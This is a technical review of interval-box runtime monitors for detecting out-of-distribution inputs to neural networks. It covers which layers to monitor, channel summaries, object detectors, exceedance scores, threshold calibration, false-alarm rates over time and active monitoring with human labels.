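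DIFFINT describes each input by how strongly it belongs to each of 200 boxes relative to the others. A small network called a decoder then reconstructs the input from these 200 numbers. Training on normal data adjusts the boxes and the decoder together to reduce the reconstruction error. DIFFINT treats a new input with a large error as an anomaly.

Diop and Plantevit prove that, with enough soft boxes, their union can approximate any closed and bounded region as closely as desired. Such a union can therefore fit curved or tilted data in principle, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the right boxes. Unlike a box fitted by minima and maxima, a learned box can also leave out points used to fit it.

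On 48 datasets, DIFFINT had the best average AUROC rank of 23 methods, at 4.10, but it was not significantly better than the next six. It is sensitive to anomalies in the training data. On seven small datasets, its mean AUROC fell from 83.3 percent with clean data to 75.1 percent when 5 percent of the training data were anomalies, and only a little further, to 72.0 percent, when 20 percent were.

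A certified variant guarantees a minimum reconstruction error for some inputs outside the boxes. Inputs that are far enough outside, and on the same sides of the boxes, have almost the same description in terms of the 200 boxes. The variant also restricts the decoder's weights so that similar descriptions give similar reconstructions. The decoder therefore reconstructs all these inputs as nearly the same point, and any of them far from that point must have a large error.

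Restricting the decoder reduces accuracy. The mean AUROC across six datasets fell from 90.8 to 85.1 percent. The AUROC fell by about one percentage point on two of them, but from 89.1 to 74.4 percent on a dataset of glass samples.

The theorem applies only if, in each feature that the boxes meaningfully restrict, the input's value is above the range of every box or below the range of every box. So it doesn't cover an input in the gap between two clusters. In the experiments, the error bound still held for every test point outside all the boxes.

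## Which internal features to bound

A monitor gives the same result for any two inputs with the same features, so it can't detect a difference that the feature map φ discards, however tight the boxes are.

Each layer computes its values from earlier ones, so a later layer can't recover a detail that the network has already discarded. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, give an extreme example. Suppose a network learns to sort the ten classes of CIFAR-10 images into two groups, animals and objects, and its late features become identical for all animals and identical for all objects. A classifier that uses only these features could get at most two of the ten classes right, for an accuracy of 20 percent. A box on these features would also accept a new kind of animal if the network gave it the same values as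 the other animals.

### The late-layer assumption

Henzinger and colleagues monitor layers close to the output because they assume the values there are similar for inputs of the same class and different for inputs of different classes. If so, each class fills a small part of the feature space, and a box can enclose it while leaving plenty of room outside for unfamiliar inputs.

The main evidence comes from a phenomenon called neural collapse. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 networks of three types on seven image datasets, and kept training them after they classified almost all the training images correctly. As training continued, the features of each class in the last hidden layer moved closer to their mean, and the class means became almost equally far apart.

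Hui and colleagues measure collapse by dividing the variation within classes by the variation between them. Suppose a feature equals 1 and 3 on two images of cats, and 9 and 11 on two images of dogs. The class means are 2 and 10, and the overall mean is 6. Each image is 1 away from its class mean, and each class mean is 4 away from the overall mean, so the ratio of squared distances is 1/16. If the feature equaled 2 on both cat images and 10 on both dog images, the ratio would be 0.

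Classes also tend to become easier to separate with depth. *How deep is deep enough?* (2018) reports that separability improves steadily from layer to layer on simple datasets such as MNIST. Parker (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, found some collapse in most hidden layers, usually more in deeper ones. But almost all of the reduction in within-class variation happened in the shallower layers, while the angles between class means kept growing with depth. Late layers may therefore help a monitor mainly by moving the classes apart.

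*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) links neural collapse to the observation that in-distribution features form clusters and OOD features tend to lie away from those clusters. Later detectors, such as *MahaVar* (2026), build on this link.

### Where the assumption fails

Hui and colleagues found that features often collapsed on training images, where the ratio approached zero, but not on test images, where it stayed well above zero for every dataset they tried. This is another reason not to fit a box to the training images, since the box shrinks along with their features and new images of the same class fall outside it. The mismatch became smaller when Hui and colleagues increased the training set from 12,500 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, because the variation fell on test images and rose on training images.

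Separation on the training images can even result purely from memorisation. *Characterizing Inter-Layer Functional Mappings of Deep Learning Models* (2019) describes a network trained on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. Its last layers still separated the "classes", although the images in each class had only their label in common.

The assumption also covers only known classes, so it doesn't imply that images of an unknown class will produce different feature values. Henzinger and colleagues plotted the softmax outputs of a network that knew three classes of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. The three probabilities add up to 1, so every output lies on a triangle whose corners represent complete certainty. Most outputs for the known classes were at the corners or along the edges, and outputs for a fourth, unknown class tended to be there too. A box on those outputs would have to reject many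 images of known classes to catch the unknown ones.

A known class may also form several clusters, in which case it needs a box for each one. In *BAM*, Wu and colleagues give the example of pedestrians, whose features need not gather around a single centre.

The layer that best detects an unusual input depends on how that input differs from the training data. In *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2025) tested every layer of a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. They scored inputs by a layer's "energy", a single number that depends mostly on the layer's largest values. Late layers tended to work best for images of new classes, while early layers also did well for corrupted versions of familiar images, such as blurred or noisy ones.

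Guglielmo and Masana used OOD labels to choose the best hidden layer for each test, and got an average AUROC of 90.3 percent on near-OOD data and 96.0 percent on far-OOD data. The energy of the network's outputs gave 87.6 and 91.2 percent. They also needed the labels to decide whether high or low energy should count as suspicious. The best of their three methods for combining all the layers without OOD labels reached 85.1 and 89.0 percent, which is worse than using the outputs alone. The hidden layers contain useful information, but an engineer without OOD examples may not know which layer to use.

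Early layers are not always more sensitive to shift. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) reports that intermediate features changed less than penultimate ones on photographs of faces from groups that were rare in the training data. This stability helps a classifier handle the shift but makes the shift harder for a monitor to detect.

### Monitoring several layers

An engineer who doesn't know which layer will react can monitor more than one. Henzinger and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The first gives each layer its own monitor and accepts an input only if all the monitors accept it. The second joins the values from all the monitored layers into one list and fits boxes to it.

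Monitoring two layers separately accepts the same inputs as monitoring their joined feature list if each class has one box. Suppose a class has box B₁ for the first layer and B₂ for the second. Each feature's minimum and maximum depend only on that feature's values, so the box around the joined list is B₁ × B₂. A pair of feature vectors (z₁, z₂) lies in B₁ × B₂ exactly when z₁ lies in B₁ and z₂ lies in B₂, which is what the separate monitors check.

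Monitoring layers separately and monitoring their joined values can give different results when a class has several clusters. Suppose that each layer has one feature, and that four training inputs from a class have the values (1, 1), (2, 2), (8, 8) and (9, 9), with the first layer's value written first. If we cluster each layer separately, both layers get the intervals [1, 2] and [8, 9], so an input with the values (1.5, 8.5) passes both monitors. If we cluster the joined values instead, we get the boxes [1, 2] × [1, 2] and [8, 9] × [8, 9], and neither contains (1.5, 8.5). Separate monitoring loses the information that low values occurred together and high values occurred together.

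Joining the layers does not always make the monitor stricter. Suppose that the training inputs combine low and high values in the two layers in all four ways, and that we use two joined clusters, one for low values in the first layer and one for high values. Both boxes cover the range from 1 to 9 in the second layer, so the monitor accepts (1.5, 5). A separate monitor on the second layer would flag this input because 5 lies in the gap. We need four joined boxes to exclude the gap, or *k*ᴸ boxes if each of *L* layers has *k* groups and every combination is present.

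Henzinger and colleagues use separate monitors. They acknowledge that joined features are more precise, but expect dependencies between layers to matter less because of the network's hierarchical structure. Joining features also increases the number of dimensions to cluster. Yahiaoui and colleagues fit boxes to joined features, but reduce the clustering problem by forming the clusters from a smaller set of features.

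In the MNIST experiment described earlier, Henzinger and colleagues trained the network on some of the ten digits and treated the rest as novel. They found that monitoring more of the last three hidden layers gave more correct warnings. The last layer alone was precise enough when the network had been trained on many digits, but when it had been trained on only a few, combinations of layers detected more than any single layer.

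A possible explanation is that a network with fewer classes can discard more information. To tell a 0 from a 1, it can ignore much of what distinguishes a 7 from either, and an earlier layer may still contain that information. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

### Three summaries for each convolutional channel

For convolutional networks, Yahiaoui and colleagues summarize each channel's grid of pre-activations with three numbers and fit boxes to those instead of to the grid itself. The three numbers are the activation fraction *f* (the share of positions with a positive value), the minimum *m* and the maximum *M*.

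For example, suppose a channel has a 2×2 grid and there are two training images. In a new image, the object has moved from the left side to the right, and the strong responses have moved with it.

| Image | Top row | Bottom row | *f* | *m* | *M* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training image | 2, −1 | 0.5, −3 | 0.5 | −3 | 2 |
| Second training image | 1.5, −2 | 1, −2.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 | 1.5 |
| New image | −1, 2 | −3, 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 | 2 |

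A box on the raw values rejects the new image because the top-left value is −1, outside the interval from 1.5 to 2. The other three values are also outside their intervals. A box on the summaries accepts the new image because the image has the same three summaries as the first training image.

Raw values are therefore a poor choice because a box on them is sensitive to an object's position, even when the object is familiar. There are also far too many of them, and each extra feature adds an interval that an ordinary input can fall outside. In the version of ResNet-18 commonly used for CIFAR images, an early layer with 64 channels and 32×32 grids has 65,536 raw values but only 192 summaries. A late layer with 512 channels and 4×4 grids has 8,192 raw values and 1,536 summaries.

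The summaries discard more than the object's position. A grid with 2 and −3 in both rows has the same three summaries as the first training image, although it contains the maximum twice. We can also rearrange the values in each channel independently without changing any summary, so the monitor doesn't record whether two patterns occurred in the same place. Monitoring a deep layer partly compensates for this, because each value there depends on a large part of the image and can reflect how the parts fit together before the monitor summarises the grid.

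Yahiaoui and colleagues also include the penultimate layer's values in the box. With two layers of 512 channels and a penultimate layer of 512 features, the box has 3,584 dimensions.

To check that the summaries still depend on the class, they plotted the summaries for CIFAR-10 with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points in a plane while trying to keep close neighbours together. For each of the three summaries, the images of each class formed a compact, separate group. But t-SNE doesn't preserve distances, so the plots don't show how well boxes would separate the classes.

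### What earlier layers and each summary add

Yahiaoui and colleagues started with a box on the penultimate layer, then added convolutional layers one at a time, from last to first. The table shows the AUROC in percent when the score is the number of violated intervals.

| Monitored layers | CIFAR-10 far-OOD | CIFAR-10 near-OOD | CIFAR-100 far-OOD | CIFAR-100 near-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penultimate only | 92.5 | 90.0 | 83.5 | 79.6 |
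| With last convolutional layer | 92.9 | 90.3 | 84.7 | 77.7 |
| With last two | 94.5 | 90.7 | 88.0 | 77.5 |
| With last three | 95.2 | 90.8 | 90.0 | 77.1 |
| With last four | 95.5 | 90.7 | 89.9 | 76.2 |

Earlier layers clearly help with far-OOD data, although the gain levels off after three. On near-OOD data, they make almost no difference for CIFAR-10 and reduce the AUROC for CIFAR-100 by 3.4 percentage points. Yahiaoui and colleagues explain that near-OOD images have similar edges and textures to the training images, so intervals on earlier-layer features don't help identify unfamiliar inputs, but ordinary inputs can still violate them. Guglielmo and Masana's finding that late layers are better for new classes fits this explanation.

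Yahiaoui and colleagues also fitted boxes to one type of feature at a time.

| Features in the box | CIFAR-10 far-OOD | CIFAR-10 near-OOD | CIFAR-100 far-OOD | CIFAR-100 near-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penultimate layer | 92.5 | 90.0 | 83.5 | 79.6 |
| Minimum | 94.3 | 90.5 | 86.4 | 77.9 |
| Maximum | 93.3 | 89.7 | 87.5 | 75.8 |
| Activation fraction | 95.8 | 90.2 | 87.2 | 72.1 |
| All combined | 94.5 | 90.7 | 88.0 | 77.5 |

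The activation fraction worked best on CIFAR-10 far-OOD and worst by far on CIFAR-100 near-OOD. The combination came first on two of the four tests and never last, so it is a sensible default when the kind of OOD input is unknown.

Yahiaoui and colleagues use the last two convolutional layers for CIFAR and only the last one for ImageNet. They say such settings have little effect on overall performance, but the choice of layers changed the CIFAR-100 far-OOD result by 6.5 points. These comparisons use the benchmark's OOD images, which an engineer building a monitor for a new system would not have.

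### Transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, represents each patch as a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a series of similar blocks. The channel summaries were designed for convolutional networks, so monitoring a transformer requires other features. For two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, Yahiaoui and colleagues use the output of the last block to form the clusters and fit the boxes. This choice again relies on the late-layer assumption, because the monitor uses no earlier layers.

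In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) used confidence scores instead of boxes to study which layers are useful in a range of image networks, most of them transformers. The final layer was the best single layer in most networks. Averaging the scores of several layers helped most with CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions, but made little difference for transformers trained as ordinary classifiers. The researchers suggest that CLIP's layers complement one another because they differ more from each other while still tending to agree on the predicted class.

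Meza De la Jara and colleagues choose the layers without OOD data by trying many combinations and keeping the one whose scores on ordinary images are the most concentrated. With ImageNet as the in-distribution data, this raised the average AUROC from 90.8 to 93.5 percent for one version of CLIP and from 89.9 to 93.4 percent for another. These results may underestimate what earlier layers could add to a box monitor. They compute an earlier layer's confidence score by passing its values through an output stage trained for the final layer, but a box can use the values directly.

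The final layer can also be a poor choice when the task is to find an unfamiliar object in a picture. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares layers of DINOv2, a 24-layer transformer, for detecting unfamiliar pixels in road scenes. Layers 16 and 21 worked best. Layers 1, 6 and 12 were not abstract enough, and layer 24 was less informative.

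### Object detectors

An object detector may find a familiar car and an unfamiliar animal in the same picture, so a single result for the whole image would be of little use. In *BAM*, Wu and colleagues instead check each detected object separately. They use Faster R-CNN, a detector that works in stages:

1. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of features.
2. A second network proposes regions that may contain an object, up to 1,000 per image in their setup.
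3. The detector converts each region into a list of numbers of fixed length.
4. Two fully connected layers, FC1 and FC2, process this list, and the detector then predicts the object's class and exact position.

*BAM* records the 1,024 values of FC1 or FC2 after ReLU for each detected object. To build the monitor, Wu and colleagues run the detector on its training images and discard low-confidence detections. For each predicted class, they fit cluster boxes to the recorded values of the remaining detections. They then check new detections against these boxes, as in a monitor for a classifier. The cluster boxes are separate from the rectangles that the detector draws around objects in the image.

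Every object has a list of the same length, wherever it appears in the picture, so objects from all positions can share the same boxes. But *BAM* can check only what the detector has found, so it cannot reject an unfamiliar object that the detector overlooks.

Wu and colleagues compared FC1 and FC2 on detectors trained on KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes. They adjusted each monitor to accept 95 percent of in-distribution objects. The table shows the percentage of OOD objects from three other image collections that each monitor then wrongly accepted, so lower is better.

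| Detector's convolutional network | Monitored layer | MS-COCO | OpenImages | PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | FC1 | 3.77 | 3.35 | 6.05 |
| ResNet-50 | FC2 | 3.69 | 1.63 | 5.24 |
| RegNetX-4.0GF | FC1 | 7.23 | 7.25 | 9.01 |
| RegNetX-4.0GF | FC2 | 7.48 | 5.07 | 9.88 |

Wu and colleagues describe FC2 as the weaker layer, but it did better in four of the six comparisons. Most of the differences are small. Both layers are close to the output, so the experiment doesn't show whether earlier convolutional features would help.

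Some detectors, such as YOLO and SSD, have no separate proposal stage. They divide the image into a grid of cells, and each cell predicts whether an object is centred there. Wu and colleagues suggest building one monitor per cell, which they call a brute-force solution and did not test. The monitors' boxes would depend on position, much like boxes on raw convolutional values. A car that is familiar in the left half of the image could trigger a warning in the right half, and each monitor would learn from only a small share of the training objects.

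## From the box to a warning

A monitor needs a rule for deciding whether to accept an input based on the comparison with the boxes. Henzinger and colleagues use the simplest rule, in which the monitor accepts an input if any box of the predicted class contains its features and otherwise outputs "do not know". The monitor therefore accepts an OOD input only if the input's features are inside a box of the class that the network predicts.

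The basic rule treats a feature just past its limit the same as one far beyond it. Henzinger and colleagues explain the two cases differently when the warning is a false alarm. If the features are just outside the box, the box is too tight and should be larger. If they are far outside, the network has processed the input in a way it never did in training, which suggests a lack of training data.

### Enlarging the boxes

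The box [1, 3] × [−1, 2] from the four-point example has its centre at (2, 0.5) and half-widths of 1 and 1.5. Enlarging it by 10 percent multiplies the half-widths by 1.1 and gives [0.9, 3.1] × [−1.15, 2.15]. To find how much enlargement a feature vector z needs, we divide its distance from the centre c by the half-width r in each feature, and take the largest result:

s(z) = maxⱼ |zⱼ − cⱼ| / rⱼ.

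For z = (3.2, 2.2), the ratios are 1.2 and 1.13, so the box has to grow by 20 percent to include the point. For z = (3, 5), the ratios are 1 and 3, so the box has to triple.

Henzinger and colleagues compute this factor for every test point outside the boxes and plot the errors for each possible enlargement, so an engineer can pick the one that gives a chosen false-alarm rate. On MNIST, with five known digits and five novel ones, enlarging the boxes by 9 percent was just enough to remove all false alarms. They derived that figure from the same images they used to count false alarms, so new images might need a little more.

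If a neuron was off for every training image, its post-activation interval is [0, 0], and enlarging it by a percentage of its width leaves it unchanged. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe a version that avoids this by moving every limit outward by a small constant δ. But the same δ is large for a neuron that ranges from 0 to 0.1 and negligible for one that ranges from 0 to 100.

Small enlargements also add up across features. Enlarging a box with 40 features by 10 percent multiplies its volume by 1.1⁴⁰, or about 45.

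*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* calculates the margin, widening the record to cover the internal values that slightly altered training inputs could produce. In an experiment with a vehicle on a track, this reduced the false-alarm rate from 0.62 to 0.125 percent. The monitor still detected about as many departures from normal conditions, such as darkness, a construction site or ice.

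### Tolerating a few violations

Another way to reduce false alarms is to keep the box unchanged but ignore a small number of violated intervals. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe a monitor by Hashemi and colleagues that gives each neuron an interval extending a fixed number of standard deviations on either side of its mean. The monitor warns only if more than α neurons are outside their intervals. On/off monitors similarly use Hamming distance to tolerate a small number of mismatched neurons.

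Tolerating a few violations greatly reduces false warnings when violations are independent. Suppose a box has 512 independent, continuous features and is fitted to 5,000 images. As calculated earlier, an ordinary new image violates at least one interval with probability 18.5 percent. The probability falls to 1.8 percent for more than one violation and 0.1 percent for more than two. But real features tend to be extreme together, so an unusual but legitimate image may violate dozens of intervals and trigger a warning even with a tolerance of two.

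The drawback of tolerance is that a tolerated feature can take any value. If we allow one violation of the box [1, 3] × [−1, 2], the monitor accepts (3, 1000). The accepted set becomes a cross made of two infinite strips, one for each feature that we might ignore. Enlargement keeps the box bounded, so it suits inputs that go slightly past many limits, while tolerance suits inputs that go far past one or two.

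### A third verdict

The basic rule uses only correctly classified training images. Wu and colleagues also fit boxes to the training images that the network wrongly assigned to each class. For an input predicted as class 1, the monitor then has three possible answers:

- "accept" if the features lie in a box of correctly classified images and in no box of misclassified ones
- "uncertain" if they lie in both kinds of box
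- "reject" if they lie in no box of correctly classified images.

In the two-class example, the box for the two misclassified inputs is [0.289, 0.389] × [0.281, 0.381]. If the four correctly classified inputs share one large box, this small box lies inside it, so the monitor labels an input with features (0.3, 0.3) "uncertain". If the correctly classified inputs have two boxes, (0.3, 0.3) falls in the gap between them and the monitor rejects it.

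With the third verdict, the monitor still rejects exactly the inputs that the basic rule would flag. The extra boxes only divide the inputs that the basic rule would accept, so they can't prevent a false alarm, and they help detect an OOD input only if it resembles a known mistake.

Wu and colleagues use the number of "uncertain" answers mainly to check the monitor. A large number may mean that the boxes are too coarse, in which case smaller clusters will separate them, or that the network mixes correctly and incorrectly classified inputs together at that layer. On MNIST, most of the monitors at the output layer gave no uncertain answers or stopped giving them once the clusters were small enough. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the network separates the two groups well, but warn that clusters containing a single image would have the same effect.

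There was also little data for the second kind of box. The network classified 99.76 percent of the 60,000 training images correctly, which leaves about 144 mistakes, or an average of 14 per class. A box fitted to 14 images covers few of the mistakes the network could make.

### Scoring how far an input is outside

Yahiaoui and colleagues replace the verdict with a number. They call a violation of an interval an exceedance, and measure it in two ways. For an input x and a class k, let each cluster c of that class have the limits L and U for feature j. The exceedance count is the number of violated intervals, for whichever of the class's boxes gives the fewest:

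EC(x, k) = min over c of Σⱼ 1[φⱼ(x) < L_cj or φⱼ(x) > U_cj].

Here 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The exceedance distance adds up how far the features lie outside their intervals, again for the box that gives the smallest total:

ED(x, k) = min over c of Σⱼ max(L_cj − φⱼ(x), 0, φⱼ(x) − U_cj).

The monitor normally uses the class the network predicts, and warns if the score is above a threshold t. With t = 0, both scores reproduce the basic rule. With t = 2, the monitor using the count warns only if there are more than two violations.

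The table compares the scores on the box [1, 3] × [−1, 2], along with the scaled distance s from the section on enlargement.

| Features | Exceedance count | Exceedance distance | Scaled distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| (3, 5) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| (3.2, 2.2) | 2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The count ranks (3.2, 2.2) as the strangest input because both of its features are outside their limits. The exceedance distance ranks (3, 5) as the strangest because its second feature is 3 above the limit, while the features of (3.2, 2.2) are each only 0.2 above. Neither order is right in general, because a slight change in lighting might push many features just past their limits, and an unfamiliar object might push one feature far past its limit.

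The exceedance distance depends on the units of the features. If we multiply the first feature and its interval by 100, the distance for (3.2, 2.2) rises from 0.4 to 20.2, while the distance for (3, 5) stays at 3. The count and the scaled distance don't change. Yahiaoui and colleagues' normalisation only partly brings the features to a common scale. A vector of 512 values with a Euclidean length of 1 has a typical entry of about 0.04, whereas activation fractions can range from 0 to 1. Their distance score therefore probably gives the fractions more weight.

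Yahiaoui and colleagues find the count easier to interpret, because it is the number of limits we would have to drop for the box to include the input. But the exceedance distance usually performed slightly better on their benchmarks.

### Averaging over classes

Both scores rely on the predicted class, which is a weak basis when the network is torn between several. Yahiaoui and colleagues therefore also compute an average over all classes, weighted by the network's softmax probabilities pₖ(x):

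Agg(x) = Σₖ pₖ(x) · AS(x, k),

where AS is either the count or the distance. If the class is treated as unknown and the probabilities are right, this is the expected score.

Suppose an input violates 2 intervals of its best "cat" box and 12 of its best "dog" box. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 and "dog" 0.01, the weighted average count is 2.1, almost the same as the count for "cat" alone. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the average rises to 6. An input between two classes scores high unless it fits the boxes of both.

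The average helped most on ImageNet, which has many similar classes, and made almost no difference on CIFAR-10. It offers little protection against confident mistakes, because when the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.999, the average depends almost entirely on the "cat" boxes.

Averaging also requires comparing each input with the boxes of every class. With the default settings on CIFAR-100, that is 2,200 boxes instead of 22. A threshold of zero no longer works, because an input inside a "cat" box still gets a positive score if the network gives any probability to a class whose boxes don't contain the input.

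### Setting the threshold

An engineer can set the threshold with in-distribution images that were not used to train the network or fit the boxes. The monitor scores these *m* images, and the engineer uses the *k*-th largest score as the threshold. If a new image is exchangeable with the held-out ones, the probability that it scores above the threshold is at most *k*/(*m* + 1). As with a box's false alarms, this is because the new image would have to rank among the top *k* of all *m* + 1 images, and each image is equally likely to do so.

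With 999 held-out images, using the 50th largest score as the threshold gives a false-alarm rate of at most 5 percent, averaged over possible held-out sets. For any one set, the true rate usually lies between about 3.7 and 6.4 percent if the score is continuous. But the exceedance count is a whole number, so many images have the same score and the engineer may not be able to get close to 5 percent. If 10 percent of images violate at least one interval and 3 percent violate at least two, the closest available false-alarm rates are 3 and 10 percent.

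A single threshold fixes only the overall rate of flagged images, so the monitor could flag 1 percent of stop signs and 15 percent of yield signs and still meet a target of 5 percent. Setting a threshold for each class prevents this, but each class then needs its own held-out images.

The threshold also gives no estimate of the miss rate, since the engineer chose it without any OOD inputs. Choosing a threshold that meets a required detection rate instead can cause many false alarms. *TRIM* (2026) describes a monitor that uses activation statistics to check a 3D object detector. Its false-alarm rate was 23.9 percent when it caught half of the errors, 64.2 percent when it caught 90 percent and 75.9 percent when it caught 95 percent.

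### False alarms over time

A false-alarm rate that sounds low for single images can be too high for a video stream. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan give the example of a car's perception system that processes 10 images per second. At a rate of 5 percent, it would raise 30 false alarms a minute. At 0.1 percent, it would still raise 36 an hour.

Successive images are also not independent, and a monitor's decisions can affect its later inputs. *ConfGuard* (2026) tested monitors for engine maintenance that check one window of data at a time and add it to their history only if it passes. Thresholds calibrated on separate windows missed the 5 percent target in continuous use, while calibrating on whole trajectories brought every monitor below it. But when the calibration data followed a smooth pattern and the engines in use switched between operating regimes, the rate averaged 4.0 percent and reached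 6.1 percent in one of ten repetitions.

A monitor can instead limit the chance of even one false alarm during a whole run. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) does this for a learned function meant to show that a controlled system stays safe. The monitor accumulates evidence against the function step by step. If the function is valid, the chance that the monitor ever raises an alarm during the run stays below a chosen level.

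However, accumulating evidence takes time. If a car drives at 20 metres per second and the monitor waits for five consecutive warnings at 10 images per second, the car travels 8 metres between the first and the fifth. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan point out that if the delay is too long, even full braking may not prevent a collision.

### Acting on a warning

After a warning, the surrounding system can withhold the predicted class, rely on another sensor, ask a person, switch to a simpler controller or stop. It can also just save the input for the developers. A false warning does almost no harm if the system only saves an image, but it is dangerous if it makes a car brake hard on a motorway.

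The more disruptive the response to an alarm, the fewer false alarms a system can tolerate. *RESCUE* (2026) calculated the tolerable rate for monitors of robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. One monitor detected 87.9 percent of a model's failures. Acting on its alarms would have done more good than harm only if the false-alarm rate had been below 1.01 percent, but the actual rate was 7.25 percent. For a second model, the limit was 0.45 percent and the actual rate 7.04 percent. In both cases, the threshold had been set for a false-alarm rate of 5 percent on validation data. An engineer should therefore work out the tolerable rate first and set the threshold to match, instead of starting from a conventional 5 percent.

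### Asking a person and learning new classes

If a person can label the flagged inputs, those labels can improve the monitor, an approach Lukina and colleagues call active monitoring. Their monitor rotates each class's training features, clusters them, and scores a new input by s, its scaled distance to the nearest cluster of the predicted class. Each class has its own threshold for s, initially 1.

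They measure the distance from the cluster's centre. If the centre is the mean of the points rather than the middle of the box, a threshold of 1 gives a box of the original size in a different place. For example, the values 0, 0, 0 and 4 have a mean of 1, and their box has a half-width of 2, so the training value 4 has a scaled distance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 and would cause a warning.

When the monitor warns, the person supplies the correct label. If the network's prediction was right, the warning was a false alarm. The monitor doesn't react to each one, but adapts when fewer than 90 percent of its warnings are correct. It then moves the cluster centres to fit the new data and raises the threshold from d* to

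d* + (s − d*) · N*/N,

where s is the flagged input's distance, N is the number of examples collected for the class and N* is a fixed number. With d* = 1, s = 1.5, N* = 300 and N = 3,000, the threshold rises to 1.05. Raising it to 1.5 would accept the input immediately, but one outlier would then determine the threshold.

If the network's prediction was wrong, the input may belong to a new class. Once the person has labelled enough examples of that class, usually 5 percent of the average class size in the original data, the program replaces the network's output layer with a larger one and retrains the network. It then builds clusters for the new class. The program also retrains the network if its accuracy falls below 95 percent of the original level. The retrained copy only assists the monitor and does not replace the original network.

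Lukina and colleagues tested this on five image datasets. They first trained each network on about half of the classes, then gave it a stream of images from all of them. The person could label at most 5 percent of the dataset, or 10 percent for EMNIST, which contains handwritten letters and digits. The researchers ran the same procedure with three other monitors: ordinary boxes, a softmax threshold of 0.9 and random warnings. The table shows each monitor's precision, which is the percentage of its warnings that were correct, followed by the number of classes the network had been trained on by the end.

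| Dataset (classes) | Label limit | Scaled distance | Ordinary boxes | Softmax | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (10) | 3,000 | 81 (10) | 60 (10) | 71 (10) | 48 (6) |
| Fashion-MNIST (10) | 3,000 | 74 (9) | 54 (9) | 70 (10) | 50 (8) |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 2,500 | 75 (10) | 61 (10) | 53 (10) | 41 (10) |
| Traffic signs (43) | 1,960 | 67 (37) | 70 (38) | 75 (34) | 29 (25) |
| EMNIST (47) | 11,280 | 81 (42) | 71 (47) | 69 (47) | 39 (47) |

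The scaled distance had the highest precision on every dataset except the traffic signs, where new signs can be very close to known ones. It also led to the fewest label requests on the other four datasets, and these requests became less frequent as the network learned more classes. But with fewer requests the network can also learn less. On EMNIST, the monitor found only 42 of the 47 classes with the scaled distance, while it found all of them even with random warnings.

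The networks did not always learn the new classes well. After adaptation, they reached 97 percent accuracy on MNIST and 87 percent on traffic signs, close to the 99 and 88 percent reached by networks trained on all classes from the start. On CIFAR-10 they reached only 54 percent, compared with 79 percent for networks trained on all classes.

These precision figures depend on how common novel inputs are. Suppose a monitor flags 80 percent of novel inputs and 20 percent of ordinary ones. If half of all inputs are novel, as at the start of this experiment, 80 percent of its warnings are correct. If one input in a hundred is novel, fewer than 4 percent of its warnings are correct, and the person spends nearly all their time on false alarms. Lukina and colleagues leave settings where novel inputs are rare to future work.

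The method also needs someone who can provide correct labels, and for medical images there may be no such person. Updates also require rebuilding the monitor, which took about a minute for MNIST but 41 minutes for CIFAR-10, mostly because of a more complex method of transforming the features.

In an extended version of the paper, Kueffner, Lukina and colleagues (2023) also retrain the network to make monitoring easier. They add the scaled distance of the training images to the training loss, so that the network packs each class more tightly. The weight on this term is zero if accuracy is at or below a chosen minimum, such as 90 percent, and rises to 0.9 at perfect accuracy. In active monitoring, precision rose by at most one percentage point on the three datasets they tried, but the traffic-sign network learned 42 classes instead of 37.

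### How widening boxes can erode detection

A box is easy to update after a false alarm because the program only has to move the violated limits outward until the input fits. If it does this after every false alarm, the box can only grow. Lukina and colleagues' thresholds likewise only rise between rebuilds.

Suppose that (3, 5) is a false alarm for the box [1, 3] × [−1, 2]. Widening the box to [1, 3] × [−1, 5] doubles its area, and the monitor now also accepts (1, 5), although no known input resembles it. The effect is much larger with more features. The recorded range of a normally distributed feature grows by about 35 percent on average when the number of recorded values rises from 1,000 to 100,000. If the ranges of 40 independent features each grow by that much, the volume of the box increases more than 100,000-fold. The added volume makes misses more likely only if OOD inputs land in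 it, but the update doesn't check whether they do.

The labels can't reveal the problem either if people see only flagged inputs, because nobody looks at an OOD input that a wider box accepts. The number of false alarms falls, so the monitor seems to be improving even if it is missing more OOD inputs. In the vehicle experiment described earlier, some monitors had no false alarms but were of little use because they hardly ever warned.

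One remedy is to give the new input its own small box, or to wait until there are enough similar inputs to form a cluster. A separate box around (3, 5) and its neighbours leaves (1, 5) outside. Engineers can also keep a fixed collection of OOD inputs and test the monitor on it after every update, although this only shows whether the monitor still detects those kinds of input.

*Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) proposes having people also label a small random share of the accepted inputs. If they check 1 percent and find three OOD inputs, the monitor has missed an estimated 300. The method uses these estimates to choose a threshold that keeps the share of OOD inputs the monitor accepts below a set limit, with a margin for chance. The title calls accepted OOD inputs "false positives" because the paper counts in-distribution inputs as positive.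 The method works with any score, so it could also set the threshold for an exceedance count or distance.

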